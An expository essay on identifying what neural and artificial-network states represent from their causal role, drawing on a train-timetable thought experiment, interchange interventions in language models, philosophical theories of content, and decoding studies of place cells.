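# Identifying what neural activity represents from its causal role

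## The question, with a train timetable as the example

In neuroscience and in research on artificial neural networks, a representation is a state inside a system that stands for something else, such as the direction a rat faces, the position of a piece on a board, or the time a train departs. Researchers look for such states by measuring activity in a brain or a network. To decide what a state stands for, they usually appeal to its causal role, which includes what causes the state, how long it lasts, what it combines with, and what it makes the system do. Experiments can establish these facts, but researchers have to infer from them that the state represents a departure time.

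That step is easiest to see in an invented case, where the experimenter can do anything.

### A commuter who has read the timetable

In the morning a commuter reads that the last train home leaves at 17:40. The walk to the station takes 15 minutes, so the commuter sets out at 17:25. Suppose the commuter's brain contains a state S that plays four causal roles. Reading the timetable sets S, so a different printed time would have put S into a different condition (perception). S then lasts all day, with the timetable out of sight (memory). S combines with whatever state holds the walking time to determine when to leave (inference). When the clock reaches that time, the commuter leaves (action).

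A state can have some of these relations and lack the rest. Activity in the retina depends on the printed figures, but it stops when the commuter looks away. The command to the leg muscles gets the commuter out of the chair, but it does not exist yet at noon. S is a candidate for holding the departure time because it has all four relations.

On an earlier day, when the timetable showed 18:10, the experimenter recorded the condition of S. This evening, after the commuter has read 17:40, the experimenter puts S into that recorded condition and changes nothing else. If S holds the departure time, the commuter should leave at 17:55 and should answer "18:10" if asked when the train departs.

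The real train still leaves at 17:40, so the commuter reaches the platform half an hour late. Philosophers call the physical state that represents something the vehicle, and what it represents the content. Here the vehicle is S, and its content, a departure at 18:10, is false this evening, so S misrepresents the departure time. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives three conditions for a state to represent a property: the state carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state can misrepresent the property. S meets all three, but philosophical theories of content have to explain why causes and effects should settle content at all.

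### A rival that predicts the same evening

Leaving at 17:55 does not settle whether S holds the train's departure time, because the commuter might have done the subtraction at breakfast and stored the time to leave in S instead. On the day of the 18:10 train, S would then have held 17:55, and copying that condition into this evening would still send the commuter out at 17:55. The spoken answer does not help much either, since a commuter who had stored only the leaving time could add the 15 minutes back and say "18:10".

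A change that matters to only one of the two readings can tell them apart. Suppose the commuter is working today at an office 25 minutes from the station, and has known this since the morning. The experimenter again copies in the condition recorded on the day with the 15-minute walk.

| | Leaves, with a 15-minute walk | Leaves, with a 25-minute walk |
|---|---|---|
| No swap (timetable shows 17:40) | 17:25 | 17:15 |
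| After the swap, if S holds the departure time | 17:55 | 17:45 |
| After the swap, if S holds the leaving time | 17:55 | 17:55 |

A commuter who stores the departure time still has to subtract the walk, so they leave earlier, at 17:45, when the walk gets longer, whereas one who stores a leaving time of 17:55 has no subtraction left to do and still leaves then. Their spoken answers about when the train departs would also differ. The commuter who works back from the stored leaving time would add 25 minutes and announce a train at 18:20, which isn't in the timetable.

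Two other results would need careful interpretation. If the commuter leaves at 17:15, S may play no part in the decision, or the brain may keep a second copy of the time somewhere else. If the commuter leaves at 17:55, the experimenter could have swapped more than S, which would invalidate the test. For example, replacing the whole brain's state with its state from the earlier day would make the commuter leave at 17:55 whatever S holds, because the swap would also restore the old 15-minute walk.

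Even a clean 17:45 only decides between the two named hypotheses. A third might be that S holds the latest moment to be on the platform. On ordinary evenings that moment is the same as the departure time, so testing the third hypothesis requires an evening when the station shuts its gates five minutes early. With the usual walk, the result would then be 17:50 if S holds the departure time and 17:55 if it holds the platform time. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about the tone and topic of a text: nobody can test whether a system treats them separately without cases where one changes and the other doesn't. Some rival hypotheses may still fit the results of every available test.

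### What researchers can do with a brain

Nobody can run the commuter experiment on a person or a mouse. Neurons in the brain are cells that signal to one another with brief electrical pulses. Researchers record those pulses with thin electrodes, or they give the cells a protein that glows when the cell is active and film them through a microscope. Both methods produce a number for each neuron at each moment. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) call any such measured pattern an internal state, a term chosen to leave open whether the pattern represents anything.

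Recordings of neural activity are now impressively large but still very partial. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* covers 621,733 neurons, but twelve laboratories pooled these from 139 mice, or about 4,500 per animal. Manley, Demas and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling*, imaged a million neurons almost at once across the mouse cortex. Imaging on that scale gives only about two readings a second, according to *Multiregion neuronal activity*, while a single pulse lasts about a thousandth of a second. A rodent brain has roughly 70 million neurons, according to *The Networking Brain*. For the human brain, Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, finds that the data support no range narrower than 61 to 99 billion.

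The commuter's two readings have a counterpart in animal experiments. In a delayed-response task, a monkey sees a cue on the left or the right, waits, and then responds. *Comparative Overview of Visuospatial Working Memory in Monkeys and Rats* reports that some neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, keep firing through the wait, and many fire at a rate that depends on the cue's side. That activity could represent either the cue the monkey saw or the movement it is about to make. In the standard task both are on the same side, so the recordings fit either reading. Niki and Watanabe therefore compared it with a task in which the monkey had to respond in a direction different from the cue's. Of the neurons whose activity during the wait differed by side, 70% varied with the cue's side and 30% with the direction of the response.

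The new rule served the same purpose in the monkey experiment as the longer walk does in the commuter example. It also showed that both readings can be right, each about different cells, which the commuter example leaves out. Still, *Neural Evidence for Different Types of Position Coding Strategies* describes the two kinds of code as hard to distinguish experimentally.

The monkey result is a correlation between the neurons' activity and either the cue or the response. It doesn't show whether the monkey's choice depended on those neurons. Baker and colleagues point out that a state may carry exactly the information a task needs, in a form that other parts of the brain could easily read, and still have no effect. They define use fairly broadly, so a state that only feeds a memory counts as used even if no behaviour follows for a long time. But showing use generally takes an intervention, in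 which the researcher sets the state from outside and watches what happens.

In brains, this can only be done imprecisely. Current from an electrode excites whatever cells and fibres lie near its tip (Hira and Isomura, 2026, *Technical development of two-photon optogenetic stimulation*). The most precise method they review gives neurons a light-sensitive protein and aims infrared laser light at hundreds of chosen cells at once. Abdeladim, Jagadisan and colleagues (2026), in *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope*, combined such stimulation with recordings from thousands of neurons across several areas of the mouse cortex. When they aimed at single cells one after another, 70% of the targets responded. The light had an effect in a zone 23 to 38 micrometres wide and 35 to 77 micrometres deep, while the body of a neuron measures about 10 micrometres. Even this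 method is still far from putting S, and only S, into the exact condition it had last Tuesday.

### What researchers can do with an artificial network

An artificial neural network is a program built from simple units arranged in layers. Each unit computes a number, called its activation, from the activations in the previous layer, using weights that training adjusts. A layer's activations, written in order, form a vector. If **h**₁ is the vector at the first layer, the network computes **h**₂ = f₁(**h**₁), then **h**₃ = f₂(**h**₂), and so on up to the output. A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and outputs a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. To generate text, the software picks one of these words or pieces, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

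To intervene on a network, a researcher fixes the activations of some units, in any layer, at chosen values and lets everything else run as usual. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) defines this formally. The researcher can also run the same input twice, changing only one number in the network. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe this level of access and control as "simply not possible in biological systems". Geiger and colleagues begin by imagining a science of the mind with unlimited power to read and set brain activity, and then observe that researchers very nearly have this power over artificial networks. They add that many authors, over several decades, have doubted that such access would by itself explain thought or behaviour. Researchers would still have to say which parts of the system correspond to which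 steps of which procedure.

Radford and colleagues (2017) provide an early, simple example of moving from correlation to intervention. They found one unit in a text-generating network whose activation followed the sentiment of the input text, so sentiment could be read from the unit. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) recounts that they then held the unit at a fixed value while the network wrote. Holding it at zero produced text that human readers judged negative, and holding it at one produced positive text. This showed that the unit also affects what the network writes.

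Sharkey and colleagues note that individual units, like individual neurons in brains, tend to respond to several kinds of thing. Researchers therefore often look for a direction instead, which is a fixed combination of many units. Take a layer with only two units and the direction (0.6, 0.8). The activations (3, 1) have the value 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6 along it. Suppose another input produces the activations (1, 5), which have the value 4.6. To copy that value across, the researcher adds the difference, 2, times the direction, and (3, 1) becomes (4.2, 2.6). The value along the direction is now 4.6, and the component at right angles to it is unchanged. Replacing a state during one input with the value it takes on another is called an interchange intervention. The commuter's swap is the same operation, with S as the direction.

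In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment very close to the timetable one on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta. They asked it questions like "It is currently 13:00. What time will it be in four hours?", including some about weekdays and months. For each quantity in the problem, they used training to search for a small set of directions (eight for months) along which swapping the values changed the answer as their hypothesis predicted.

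In one pair of prompts, for example, the researchers copy part of the model's state from "six months after October" into "two months after April". If this has no effect, the model should still answer June. If the copied part holds the starting month, the model should add two months to October and answer December. If it holds the answer to the first question, the model should answer April.

Which of these happens depends on the depth in the network. Just before the main computing step of layer 18, swapping either the starting value or the number of months, days or hours to add gave the predicted answer more than 95% of the time. Immediately after that step, swapping the starting month worked about 80 percentage points less often, while swapping the result now worked almost every time. In the timetable example, the earlier state holds the train's departure time and the later one holds the time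 the commuter should leave.

A further possibility is that the state at layer 18 holds a number instead of a month, which swaps between month questions could not have revealed. To find the month six months after August, the eighth month, the model might add 6 and 8, and later layers might turn 14 into February. Either 14 or February would lead to the same answer when copied into another month question, so Feucht and colleagues copied the state into plain addition problems, where the two predictions differ. In more than 60% of cases the model gave the predicted sum, sometimes with an extra 100 added, and the swap never made it name a month.

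## Why causal role is thought to settle what a state represents

The commuter's state S was a candidate for holding the departure time because reading the timetable set S and the commuter then acted on S. But those causes and effects involve only ink, neurons and leg muscles, and it isn't obvious how they could make S about a train. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) likewise ask what makes a vector inside an artificial network represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. Philosophers call an answer to this question a theory of content. Most such theories appeal to causal facts, but they disagree about which ones matter.

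### Mental states defined by their causes and effects

*Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (Lewis, 1972) gives one of the simplest arguments for starting from causal role. Everyday talk ties each kind of mental state to its typical causes and effects. Thirst, for instance, is the state that going without water typically causes and that typically makes a person look for a drink. If "thirst" means this, whichever physical state has those causes and effects is thirst. Lewis observes that philosophers who identified mental states with brain states had usually treated the identification as an optional step, taken to keep science simple. He argues that it instead follows from the definition and the physiological facts about which state has that causal role.

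A belief also has a content, such as that the train leaves at 17:40. Lewis assigned contents to all of a person's beliefs and desires together, choosing the assignment that makes the person mostly reasonable given what they have seen and what they do. A commuter who reads "17:40", wants to get home and sets out at 17:25 makes far more sense if they believe the train leaves at 17:40 than if they believe it leaves at noon. So causal facts about the whole person determine the content of S.

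Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, recommended a related approach, conceptual-role semantics, to cognitive scientists. It holds that the meaning of an internal symbol is the part it plays in perception, thought and decisions. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, includes in this role the effects a thought would have had if the stimuli or the person's other states had been different. The longer walk to the station tested an effect of this kind.

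A causal role that includes everything a state would do also includes its mistakes. Suppose a horse in poor light triggers the state that dogs normally trigger. That response is then part of the state's role, just as the response to dogs is. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because the state then seems to mean "dog, or horse in poor light", in which case it is never wrong. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, add a second difficulty from Fodor. The dog affects the brain through reflected light and an image on the retina, so the theory has to explain why the state represents the dog and not one of these.

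### What the frog's state means

Philosophers have tested their theories of representation on the frog for decades. A frog snaps at small dark moving things. Activity in its optic tectum, a midbrain region that receives signals from the eyes, responds to these things and helps produce the snap. Baker, Lange and colleagues mention studies in which frogs reportedly attacked cardboard cutouts that had only the general shape and movement of worms. The activity might mean "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing".

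| What passes the frog | If the state means "fly" | If it means "food" | If it means "small dark moving thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | True | True | True |
| An edible beetle | False | True | True |
| A pellet on a thread | False | False | True |

Suppose the frog snaps at all three. The two readings of S in the commuter example predicted different leaving times, but these three readings predict the same snaps and differ only in which ones count as mistakes. More experiments on the same frog could show in finer detail what makes it snap, but a defender of "fly" can call every snap at something else an error. Deciding between the readings requires a standard of error, and most theories base theirs on the past.

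Fred Dretske started from indication, the idea that a state represents whatever it carries information about. By itself, this idea gives the frog's state the content "small dark moving thing", or whatever mixture of things triggers it, and does not allow for mistakes. Dretske later proposed that an indicator becomes a representation when the system starts using it to control some movement because of what it indicates. The indicator then has a function, and mistakes are possible because it can fail to perform that function.

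Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander hold that natural selection determines a trait's function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals still have hearts, so pumping is the heart's function. Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2021), in *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience*, call such theories backward-looking. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, applies the idea to neural activity in the frog. If the activity helped ancestral frogs reproduce by carrying information about flies, then carrying that information is its function today, and it represents flies.

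However, those ancestors detected flies by responding to dark moving spots, and detecting flies helped them because flies are food. The same history therefore fits all three readings, and Millikan and Neander choose between them differently. Millikan looks at the mechanisms that use the state, which here control the tongue and the gut. They feed the frog only when there is food in front of it, so the state means "food". Neander looks at the mechanism that produces the state. Selection favoured eyes that respond to small dark moving things, so a frog's eyes are working properly even when it snaps at a pellet, and the state means "small dark moving thing". Neander's answer suits a physiologist explaining how frog vision works, while Millikan's suits a biologist explaining why snapping keeps frogs alive.

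Nicholas Shea's theory, varitel semantics, summarised in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023), starts from what the system achieves. A task function is something the system does robustly and that selection or learning has stabilised. A state represents a condition if its correlation with that condition helps explain how the system performs the task. Shea also requires this explanatory role to be unmediated. If the frog's task is to get fed, this requirement seems to favour "food" as the content, since the correlation with dark spots helps only because dark spots are usually edible. If the task is to hit moving specks with the tongue, the answer changes. Baker, Lange and colleagues describe the frog's content as still under debate.

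### Matching a structure

Robert Cummins argues in *Interpretational Semantics* that it would be circular to explain representation as correlation with the world, because cognitive scientists posit representations to explain how a system gets into states that correlate with the world.

The alternative is to look at the relations among a whole set of states. Nothing in the causal history of a pocket calculator's "3" key connects it to the number three. But the calculator's states can be matched with numbers so that the steps between states correspond to addition, and under that matching the states represent numbers. A street map works similarly, since the distances between its marks correspond to distances between places. Shea's theory allows for both this kind of correspondence and correlation.

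Neighbouring parts of the frog's tectum respond to neighbouring parts of its visual field. This structure can settle which location the activity represents, but not whether it represents a fly, food or a spot.

Correspondences are also easy to find. Anyone can pair a dozen objects with another dozen so that some relation among the first set matches some relation among the second. Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski therefore require the similarity itself to make a causal difference. If someone redrew a map of Toronto so that it matched the streets less well, a traveller using it should get lost more often, which an experimenter can test. But Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects to tying content to success. A traveller who lines up the map's compass rose the wrong way round will fail reliably but still has a map of Toronto. A map's usefulness depends on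 the procedure for reading it, so a test that changes only the map has to hold that procedure fixed.

Landau and Keren raise a similar problem for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the proposal that large AI models increasingly arrange their inputs alike because they are all approximating one reality. The evidence comes from comparing which pairs of inputs each model treats as similar, but two models can share an arrangement without anyone knowing what either arrangement represents. Landau and Keren also cite a 2026 follow-up in which many of the reported similarities disappeared once the researchers accounted for the chance matches that larger models produce.

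### A duplicate with no history

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing a molecule-for-molecule copy of a human being. Suppose this Swampman is a copy of the commuter at noon. It has a state just like S, sets out at 17:25 and answers "17:40" if anyone asks about the train. But Swampman has no ancestors that benefited from such a state, and it never read a timetable. On a strictly historical theory, its copy of S represents nothing.

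Many people find it hard to accept that having a function depends on having an evolutionary history. In *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, an online discussion, one participant brings up "swamp hearts", which have no evolutionary past but still pump. The participant thinks that denying them a function misses why we care about functions.

Shea accepts part of the historical verdict. According to Landau and Keren, Shea holds that a new Swampman has no settled contents at first but can acquire them. Its states take on functions as it acts, learns from feedback and settles into ways of succeeding. The history a state needs can therefore be quite short, and learning can supply it, which makes the theory easier to apply to systems that never evolved. Still, on this view, Swampman and the commuter differ in content on the first evening, although their present internal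 causes and effects are the same. If Shea is right, an experimenter with complete control over S would still need to know something about its past to determine what it represents.

Forward-looking theories avoid this problem by defining functions through present goals. Baker, Lansdell and Kording describe a goal as an outcome that the system would adjust its behaviour to reach from many starting points and despite obstacles. Swampman has goals in this sense, since it would walk round a closed road to reach the station. But it is hard to say which systems have goals. A marble ends up at the bottom of a bowl wherever it starts, yet few people would say it is trying to get there. An animal's goals may also conflict. Backward-looking theories have difficulty with novelty, because people represent technologies that did not exist a generation ago. Justin Garson replies that selection can also operate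 among the connections in a single brain.

### Ramsey's demand

A state can have the right causes, the right effects and a long history of selection, and still only pass a signal along. In a rifle, the trigger moves the firing pin and the pin sets off the cartridge. The pin's movement carries information about the trigger and causes the shot, and a designer put the pin there to do that. But nobody needs to say that the pin represents the trigger, because the mechanical account already explains the shot.

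William Ramsey asks anyone who calls a state a representation to show that it functions as one. Yetman quotes Ramsey's complaint that researchers call nearly any causal step between a network's input and output a representation, and that this makes the theory "utterly vacuous". Baker, Lansdell and Kording count Ramsey among the philosophers who doubt that researchers can find internal states whose causal role depends on the information they carry.

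The frog's state is a less convincing example of representation because it works much like the firing pin. A spot appears, the state follows, and the tongue shoots out. The commuter's S is a better example because it lasts when the timetable is out of sight, and its effect on the leaving time depends on how long the walk is. Treating S as standing in for the departure time helps explain why the same condition of S makes the commuter leave one office at 17:25 and another at 17:15.

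Yetman tries to meet the demand with four conditions that are jointly sufficient for representation: the state carries information about a feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a part in the mechanism that produces the behaviour. The second condition excludes cases where something is used but the information it carries is not, as when someone mops up spilled milk with a map of Toronto. "Robust" means that the behaviour survives small changes in circumstances. An account in terms of goals and places can explain how a squirrel reaches a bird feeder from many directions, whereas an account in terms of muscles and nerves would need a different explanation for each route. I think this is the best available answer to Ramsey, but it makes representation a matter of degree, since behaviour can be more or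 less robust.

### Four lists of criteria

Researchers have turned these theories into checklists. Harding takes the three conditions that the commuter's S met (information, use and possible misrepresentation), which philosophers of cognitive science widely endorse, and gives a way to test each one in a language model. To test for information, the researcher fits a probe, a model that predicts a property of the text from the network's activations, and checks whether it succeeds on new text. To test for use, the researcher removes the information and checks whether the network's output gets worse. To test for misrepresentation, the researcher corrects the state on one input and checks whether the output gets better.

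Harding imagines that BERT, a language model from Google, wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. BERT may be representing "waltzes" as a verb. If so, editing the relevant state towards "noun" should make BERT more likely to judge the sentence grammatical. The edit has to leave all other information unchanged, because an edit that also scrambled information about the rest of the sentence's grammar could change the judgement for another reason. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers use the state, so Harding suggests checking each edit against many different probes.

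Baker, Lansdell and Kording propose four criteria for neural activity to represent something. The activity must correspond to that thing, affect behaviour, be the only activity with its causal role, and serve a purpose that determines when it is in error. The third criterion, which is unusual, is meant to exclude activity that merely relays a signal. It implies that if two parallel groups of neurons can each drive the behaviour, neither alone is the representation, although the two together may be. This is demanding, because a brain might well keep a second copy of the departure time, and that copy could still represent the time, just as a backup copy of a phone number still represents the number.

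Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Desiderata of evidence for representation in neuroscience*, formalise what neuroscientists already look for. They use entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits: a fair coin toss has 1 bit, and a choice among four equally likely options has 2. The mutual information I(s; r) is the number of bits by which knowing the neural response r reduces uncertainty about a feature s. With n for some other feature, three of their four criteria are:

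- sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)
- specificity = I(s; r) / H(r)
- invariance = 1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s), where "| s" means that s is already known

Their example is a brain response to ripe apples. Suppose half the apples are ripe, and the response has four equally common levels, two of which occur only with ripe apples and two only with unripe ones. Then H(s) is 1 bit, H(r) is 2 bits and I(s; r) is 1 bit. Sensitivity is 1, because the response always reveals whether the apple is ripe. Specificity is only 0.5, because half of the variation in the response is unrelated to ripeness. If that half is random noise, the response is fully invariant to colour. If it follows whether the apple is red or green, and colour is unrelated to ripeness, invariance is 0. The fourth criterion, functionality, requires the rest of the brain to use the response, for instance to decide whether to eat the apple.

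Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) sort uses of "representation" into three levels. At Level 1, any state that carries information counts, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. At Level 2, the information must also be relevant to a goal or in a format that something could readily use. The retina's output, for instance, contains an object's identity, but not in a readily usable format, because later stages have to do a lot of processing to extract it. At Level 3, the system must actually use the state. They don't rank the levels, since each suits different research. In an informal poll at a 2024 conference, some researchers said they think about representation at a higher level than the one they publish at, and none said the reverse.

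All four lists include information and causal use, though Baker, Lange and colleagues require use only at the third level. The lists differ most over error. Harding requires that misrepresentation be possible, and Baker, Lansdell and Kording require a purpose that defines misrepresentation. Pohl and colleagues allow for inaccurate representations, but none of their four measures determines which responses are inaccurate.

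### A face or a socket

That omission matters because information alone can favour the wrong content. People sometimes see faces in electrical sockets. Baker, Lange and colleagues suppose that such sockets produce the same activity as real faces in the fusiform face area, a part of the human brain that responds strongly to faces, though the recordings behind the example did show some differences. We would naturally say that the activity means "face" and misrepresents the socket. But we could equally say that it means "face or face-like socket" and is accurate in both cases.

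The second description even scores better on Pohl and colleagues' measures. For example, a person might see 40 pictures of faces, 10 of face-like sockets and 50 of other things. If a state switches on for every face and socket and for nothing else, its sensitivity and specificity are both 1 as a signal of "face or socket", but about 0.63 and 0.61 as a signal of "face". Functionality doesn't favor "face" either if the person takes a second look in both cases. Any mistake can be redescribed this way by adding whatever caused it to the content.

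Harding's test for misrepresentation doesn't rule out reading the state as "face or socket" either. To apply the test, a researcher checks whether correcting the state improves the output, so they must already have chosen a property and a measure of good output. If the property is "face or socket", the state is already correct about the socket and there is nothing to fix. Baker, Lange and colleagues get a standard of error from the task. If the task is to identify other people, responding to a socket is a failure. They accept that this doesn't settle disputes about how the task should be described.

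Ancestors who noticed faces benefited from it, and sockets never contributed to that benefit, so a theory that bases content on evolutionary history can exclude "or socket" from what the state represents. Such a theory has more trouble choosing between "fly", "food" and "dark spot" in the frog's case, because these nearly always occurred together in the frog's evolutionary past.

A reader's comment on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue for researchers who study the inside of AI models, suggests a standard for misrepresentation that doesn't depend on a state's history. Suppose someone sees a cow at night and their "horse" state becomes active. The state is mistaken if it makes them expect a torch to reveal a horse. If they expect a horse or a cow with equal probability, the state may mean "horse, or cow at night". Like Block's view, this standard makes content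 depend on what a state leads to, and it gives experimenters something to measure. However, a prediction is itself a representation, so its content needs explaining too. The standard is also hard to apply to a creature that predicts very little, as the frog may.

### Error relative to what a system is for

AI systems raise a new form of the problem because it is unclear whether they have the right kind of history. *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, a 2026 conference abstract, points out that language models learn from text written by people, with almost no direct causal contact with the things it describes. Training might select a state for carrying information about grapefruit, or only for carrying information about how people write about grapefruit. It is also unclear whether training is the kind of selection or learning that creates functions at all.

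*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* proposes that the standard of error comes from the people who design, deploy or use the system. If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, answering them is its deployment function, even though its training rewarded predicting the next word. The function of a part of the network is whatever it does that helps the chatbot answer those questions. If a state helps the chatbot answer questions by carrying information about grapefruit, it represents grapefruit, and it misrepresents when it fails to carry that information.

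The proposal doesn't require the engineers to know that the state exists. Roman concrete lasts in seawater because minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The builders didn't know this, but on this view forming those plates was still the minerals' function, because it served the builders' purpose in making the concrete. The abstract's main argument is that interpretability researchers want to know why a model succeeds or fails at what people use it for now, which may differ from what training rewarded.

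On this proposal, what a network's states represent can depend on what the network is used for. Suppose one company uses an image model to count the people in a room, and another uses an exact copy to find objects that look like faces for a photography website. In both copies, the same state responds to an electrical socket that looks like a face. The response is an error in the first company's copy but correct in the second's, although no experiment on the two networks could find a difference between them.

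## Evidence from recording: what sets the state

The commuter's state S had four causal roles. The first was in perception, where reading the timetable set the state. To test a claim like this, researchers change something in the world, record the internal state each time, and check whether they can tell from the state what they changed.

### Fitting a decoder and testing it

Suppose an experimenter shows the commuter a different timetable on each of 200 mornings, picking the departure time at random, and records the firing rates of 50 neurons at noon. A computer uses 150 of those mornings to fit a decoder, a formula that predicts the departure time from the firing rates. A linear decoder multiplies each neuron's rate by a weight, then adds the results and a constant. The computer searches for the weights that bring the predictions closest to the printed times. The experimenter then applies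 the formula to the other 50 mornings.

Those held-out mornings matter because a linear decoder with as many weights as mornings can usually match every printed time exactly. With 150 neurons and 150 mornings, it could do so even if the neurons had nothing to do with trains, but its predictions for new mornings would then be useless.

The usual score is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the decoder's average squared error to the average squared error from always guessing the mean. If guessing the mean is typically off by 60 minutes and the decoder by 30, R² is 1 − 900/3600 = 0.75. A perfect decoder scores 1, and one that does worse than guessing the mean scores below 0.

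Because the experimenter picked the times at random, a good score shows that the timetable affected the neurons. Pohl and colleagues note that experimenters usually control the stimulus, so this causal claim is rarely in doubt. It is harder to know which aspect of the stimulus mattered. If later trains also have longer lines of small print beside them, the neurons might be responding to the length of the small print rather than the train's time.

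### Processing loses information but can make it easier to read

Mutual information, unlike a decoding score, doesn't depend on a particular decoder. It is defined as I(s; r) = H(s) − H(s | r), where H(s) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s). If four trains are equally likely and leave at different times, a neural state that only separates the two earlier trains from the two later ones carries 1 of the 2 bits needed to identify the departure time.

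If a decoder succeeds on held-out cases, the neural activity carries information about the variable being decoded. Pohl and colleagues explain that the decoder gives only a lower limit on the amount of information, because a better decoder might extract more. For example, a neuron might fire fastest for the earliest and latest trains and slowest for those in between. A linear decoder could find no trend in the neuron's firing rate, even though the rate carries information about the time.

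Now suppose that a first stage r₁ depends on the timetable, and that a second stage r₂ gets everything it has about the timetable from r₁. The information in both stages together can be added up in either order:

I(s; r₁) + I(s; r₂ | r₁) = I(s; r₂) + I(s; r₁ | r₂)

Once r₁ is known, r₂ adds no information about s, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right can't be negative, so I(s; r₂) ≤ I(s; r₁). This result, the data processing inequality, means that a stage can't carry more information about the input than the stage that feeds it.

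Later stages can change the format of the information. Suppose a staircase lamp has a switch on each floor and is on when the switches are in different positions. Two units record the positions, a and b, as 0 or 1. Together they determine whether the lamp is on, but no linear decoder can read this from them. A linear decoder computes w₁a + w₂b + c and predicts "on" when the result is above some threshold. Its values for the two "off" cases, (0, 0) and (1, 1), add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c, and so do its values for the two "on" cases. The two "on" values therefore can't both be above the threshold unless at least one "off" value is too.

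If the next layer has one unit that is active only for (1, 0) and another that is active only for (0, 1), adding the two gives the right answer. That layer has lost information, since it no longer distinguishes (0, 0) from (1, 1), but it has made the state of the lamp easy to read.

The inequality also sets a ceiling on decoding scores, so a low score may reflect an input that carries little information. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained small networks to estimate an effect from several noisy studies, which required them to infer how much the true effect varied between studies. On a harder set of inputs, R² for decoding that variation from the networks fell from 0.64 to 0.34. But the best possible score from the inputs also fell, from 0.76 to 0.40, so decoding still reached about 85% of the maximum.

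### Why decoders are usually linear

A unit in an artificial network first takes a weighted sum of its inputs, and neurons do something roughly similar, so whatever a linear decoder can read is about one step away from being usable by the next stage. Linear decoders also need less data than more powerful ones. A powerful decoder may do the computation itself, as a large network would if it learned to recognise objects from the retina's output.

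This reasoning assumes that the next stage reads by weighted sums and receives signals from all the recorded cells. Baker and colleagues question both assumptions, and compare the problem to an encrypted file, which only someone with the key can read. The linear test may be too strict, because single neurons can compute nonlinear functions, or too lenient, because each neuron connects to only a small share of the cells around it. Pohl and colleagues think experiments rather than a rule adopted in advance should determine how complicated a brain's code is.

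The result also depends on how the researcher describes the quantity. Othello-GPT is a network trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, in which a move can flip the opponent's discs to the other colour. Garg's linear decoder predicted whether each square was black, white or empty with 74% accuracy, which is worse than the 80% reached by a decoder that used only who had placed each disc and ignored every flip. But when the categories were "belongs to the player about to move", "belongs to the opponent" and "empty", a linear decoder was 99% accurate.

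The difference arises because a disc's colour depends on ownership and turn in the same way that the lamp depends on its two switches. A disc is black if it belongs to the player about to move and that player is black, or if neither is true. The 74% score was due more to the researcher's choice of categories than to any lack of information about the board.

### Place cells and the rat's next turn

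The hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory, contains neurons called place cells. Each fires mainly when the animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky discovered them in rats in 1971, and by 1993 researchers could decode a rat's position from many place cells recorded together. Pohl and colleagues describe the controls that supported the view that these cells represent position. Experimenters turned off the lights, changed the smells and textures, and rotated the maze, and many of the cells kept firing at the same position in the room. But the cells stop firing when someone holds the animal still, so their firing depends on more than position.

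Place-cell activity is harder to interpret in mazes where different routes share a corridor. In a T-maze, a rat runs up a central stem and turns left on one run and right on the next. Many place cells active on the stem fire at different rates before left and right turns. *Temporal context and latent state inference in the hippocampal splitter signal* (Duvelle, Grieves and van der Meer, 2023) reviews dozens of studies of these "splitter cells". Since the rat is in the same place both times, the cells could be signalling where it intends to go.

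A rat that is about to turn left may already be running closer to the left wall, with its head turned and at a different speed. Place cells respond to all of these. In one of the first T-maze experiments, 94% of the place cells active on the stem fired differently before left and right turns, and 67% still did after the researchers accounted for speed, head direction and sideways position. The rat's posture and movement could therefore explain the difference in about a quarter of the cells.

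The same problem was more serious in the medial prefrontal cortex. Euston and McNaughton (2006), in *Apparent Encoding of Sequential Context in Rat Medial Prefrontal Cortex*, studied sequences that repeat an element, such as A-B-C-B-A. To continue correctly from B, the rat has to keep track of whether it is on the way out or on the way back. Activity in this area appeared to differ between the two, but variation in the rats' behaviour accounted for the difference. Gupta (2024), in *Neural Correlates of Position, Progress, and Action During Reward-Guided Sequence Navigation*, a thesis that Euston supervised, found the same problem. Activity that seemed to anticipate the rat's next turn could not be used to predict it on single runs, and preparatory movements seemed to explain the original pattern.

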